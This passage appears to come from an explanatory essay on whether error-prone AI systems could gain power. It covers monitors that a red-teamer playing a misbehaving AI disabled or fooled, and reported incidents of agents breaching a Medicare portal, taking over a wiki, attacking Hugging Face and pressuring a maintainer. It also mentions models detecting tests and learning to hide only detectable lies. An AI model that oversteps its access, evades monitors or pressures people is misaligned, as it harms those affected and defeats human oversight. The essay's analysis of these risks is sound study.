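The evidence partly supports this argument. Political experts forecast only slightly better than chance, researchers struggle to tell good chief executives from lucky ones, and METR found agents weaker at strategy than at software. But a system may not need to see far ahead if it can react quickly. A sailor who can't predict next month's weather can still cross an ocean by adjusting course, and a trader with a small edge can get rich without a long-range plan. A reader of the essay also objects that a system needs to find only one long-range strategy with a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every one.

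According to a related argument, even a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at nearly everything, would make serious mistakes. Practical skill comes largely from trying things and failing, and a more capable system will try harder things. Expert skiers, for example, still fall because they attempt slopes that beginners avoid.

This is plausible but not very comforting. A chess grandmaster loses games to other grandmasters but almost never to a beginner, and taking power from people might be similarly easy for such a system. Its mistakes could also be deadly if it were experimenting with, say, new physics. They offer some protection only if the system knows it cannot foresee them all and therefore avoids drastic actions.

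### Checking and procedure

People are unreliable too, but they can reach high reliability together by following procedures and checking one another's work. AI systems could do the same. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time and takes the majority answer from several independent attempts. With three attempts its error rate falls from 10 to 2.8 per cent, with five to 0.9 per cent, and with nine to 0.09 per cent. Building a bigger model usually reduces errors more slowly. If the error rate fell with the square root of computing power, using nine times as much would only reduce it from 10 to 3.3 per cent.

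Majority votes help less when the voters are copies of one model, because the copies share blind spots. Such votes are also hard to hold in secret. METR had a researcher spend some weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI system to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

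The most capable models need to reason in words to solve hard problems, so monitors can read much of their planning. A system that plotted in secret would have to either give up much of the checking that makes unreliable people reliable or leave a record of that checking.

### Opponents who also make mistakes

A system's chances also depend on how well people defend themselves. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that most stories of AI takeover feature a brilliant AI system because they assume reasonably competent opponents. It collects examples of carelessness at AI companies. A programming error at OpenAI reversed the signal used to train a model, pushing it towards the sexually explicit text it was meant to avoid. Staff noticed only after training had finished. A director of alignment at Meta had to run to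 her computer to stop an agent from deleting her email.

The post imagines governments ordering companies to switch off safeguards, companies rejecting a safety technique because it adds 2 per cent to costs, and people openly helping a hostile AI system because they find it exciting or profitable. If people behave this badly, steps 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's argument become more likely even if AI does not improve. Truth Terminal supports part of this, since strangers willingly gave the bot money.

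The other examples mostly show how people behave when little seems to be at stake. They are weaker evidence of how governments would respond to an open attack, when they could use armies and cut off electricity. One commenter doubts that mediocre AI systems could kill everyone, because a large disaster would probably disrupt the chip factories and research laboratories first and leave survivors. Such systems might therefore do enormous damage without gaining lasting power.

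### Whether people would forgive an AI system

Human careers may also be a misleading guide because people forgive one another. Boards wait years before dismissing a chief executive, and voters re-elect politicians who have failed. These leaders have allies, legal rights and often a record of earlier success. An AI system would need to be more reliable than they are if people distrusted it enough to shut it down after one serious error.

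Events in 2026 provide a partial test. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
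|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs and saw no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. By 24 September the government had told the public about it, and the prime minister had criticised OpenAI's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

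A 54-day delay would be very useful to an agent that kept trying, even if each attempt had only a small chance of success.

Discovery was slow in another case too. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings in September. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

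People found out much faster in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it told the public the next day. Three technical accounts of the attack followed in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

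AISI had its own incident in July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took hostile actions against a real software project and pressured its maintainer during a cybersecurity test with internet access. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October, reports that no harm resulted.

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept offering advanced agents after these errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' vending benchmark in September, and Anthropic released the next version of Mythos in November. So one serious error does not necessarily end a model line, probably because the models are so useful and these errors did little lasting harm.

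A company can keep selling an AI model while retraining it, restricting its access or monitoring it more closely. When AISI replayed its July scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, though they also said more often that they were being tested. Retraining might remove a model's aims altogether, whereas a dismissed executive takes his ambitions to the next job. A power-seeking system needs its aims to survive, and they could be lost even if the company keeps selling the system's successors.

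The agents in OpenAI's incidents also seem to have overstepped mainly to finish their tasks. The Medicare agent had a short research assignment, the kind of goal Barak and Edelman consider less dangerous. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. People would probably be less forgiving of an agent that did.

### Failed attempts as warnings

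If AI systems tried to gain power while they were still likely to fail, people would see failures first. With a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, systems would fail 99 times on average before the first success, and with a 5 per cent chance they would fail 19 times. But if systems waited until they had a 50 per cent chance, as coup plotters seem to do, they would fail only once on average, and half the time the first attempt would succeed.

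Error-prone systems therefore give the most warning if they also misjudge their own chances. Carlsmith calls early failures "warning shots" and expects weaker systems to produce them. He expects fewer of them as systems improve, because a system that understands why power is useful may soon learn to avoid getting caught. People could then wrongly conclude they had solved the problem.

Minor warnings are already common. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its recent models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of these happened during real use. It also found more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated. Frequent small incidents may alert people, but may also make misbehaviour seem normal.

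People can respond only to failures they hear about. OpenAI says it used to treat misalignment, meaning behaviour its designers did not intend, largely as a research question and described it in research publications, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident instead and disclosed it much faster as a result. After that attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them says the company refused to answer, according to Fortune. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour only after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode.

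A failure is also more likely to lead to change if it is alarming and has an obvious cause. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear accidents, which helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Climate change prompted a much weaker response. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem kept growing, partly because so many countries and companies contribute to it.

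The Medicare breach was more like a nuclear accident, though on a far smaller scale, because a single failure prompted a response. It led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reports that it strengthened the case for an AI safety law planned for 2027. Gradual disempowerment would be more like climate change, because there might never be a single failure that made people stop.

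Even people who take a warning seriously may fix only the problems they can see. Carlsmith writes that a model penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its developers would detect. Competition can also weaken the response. A company that withdraws a risky agent may lose customers to a rival that keeps one running, which gives the company a reason to bring its own agent back.
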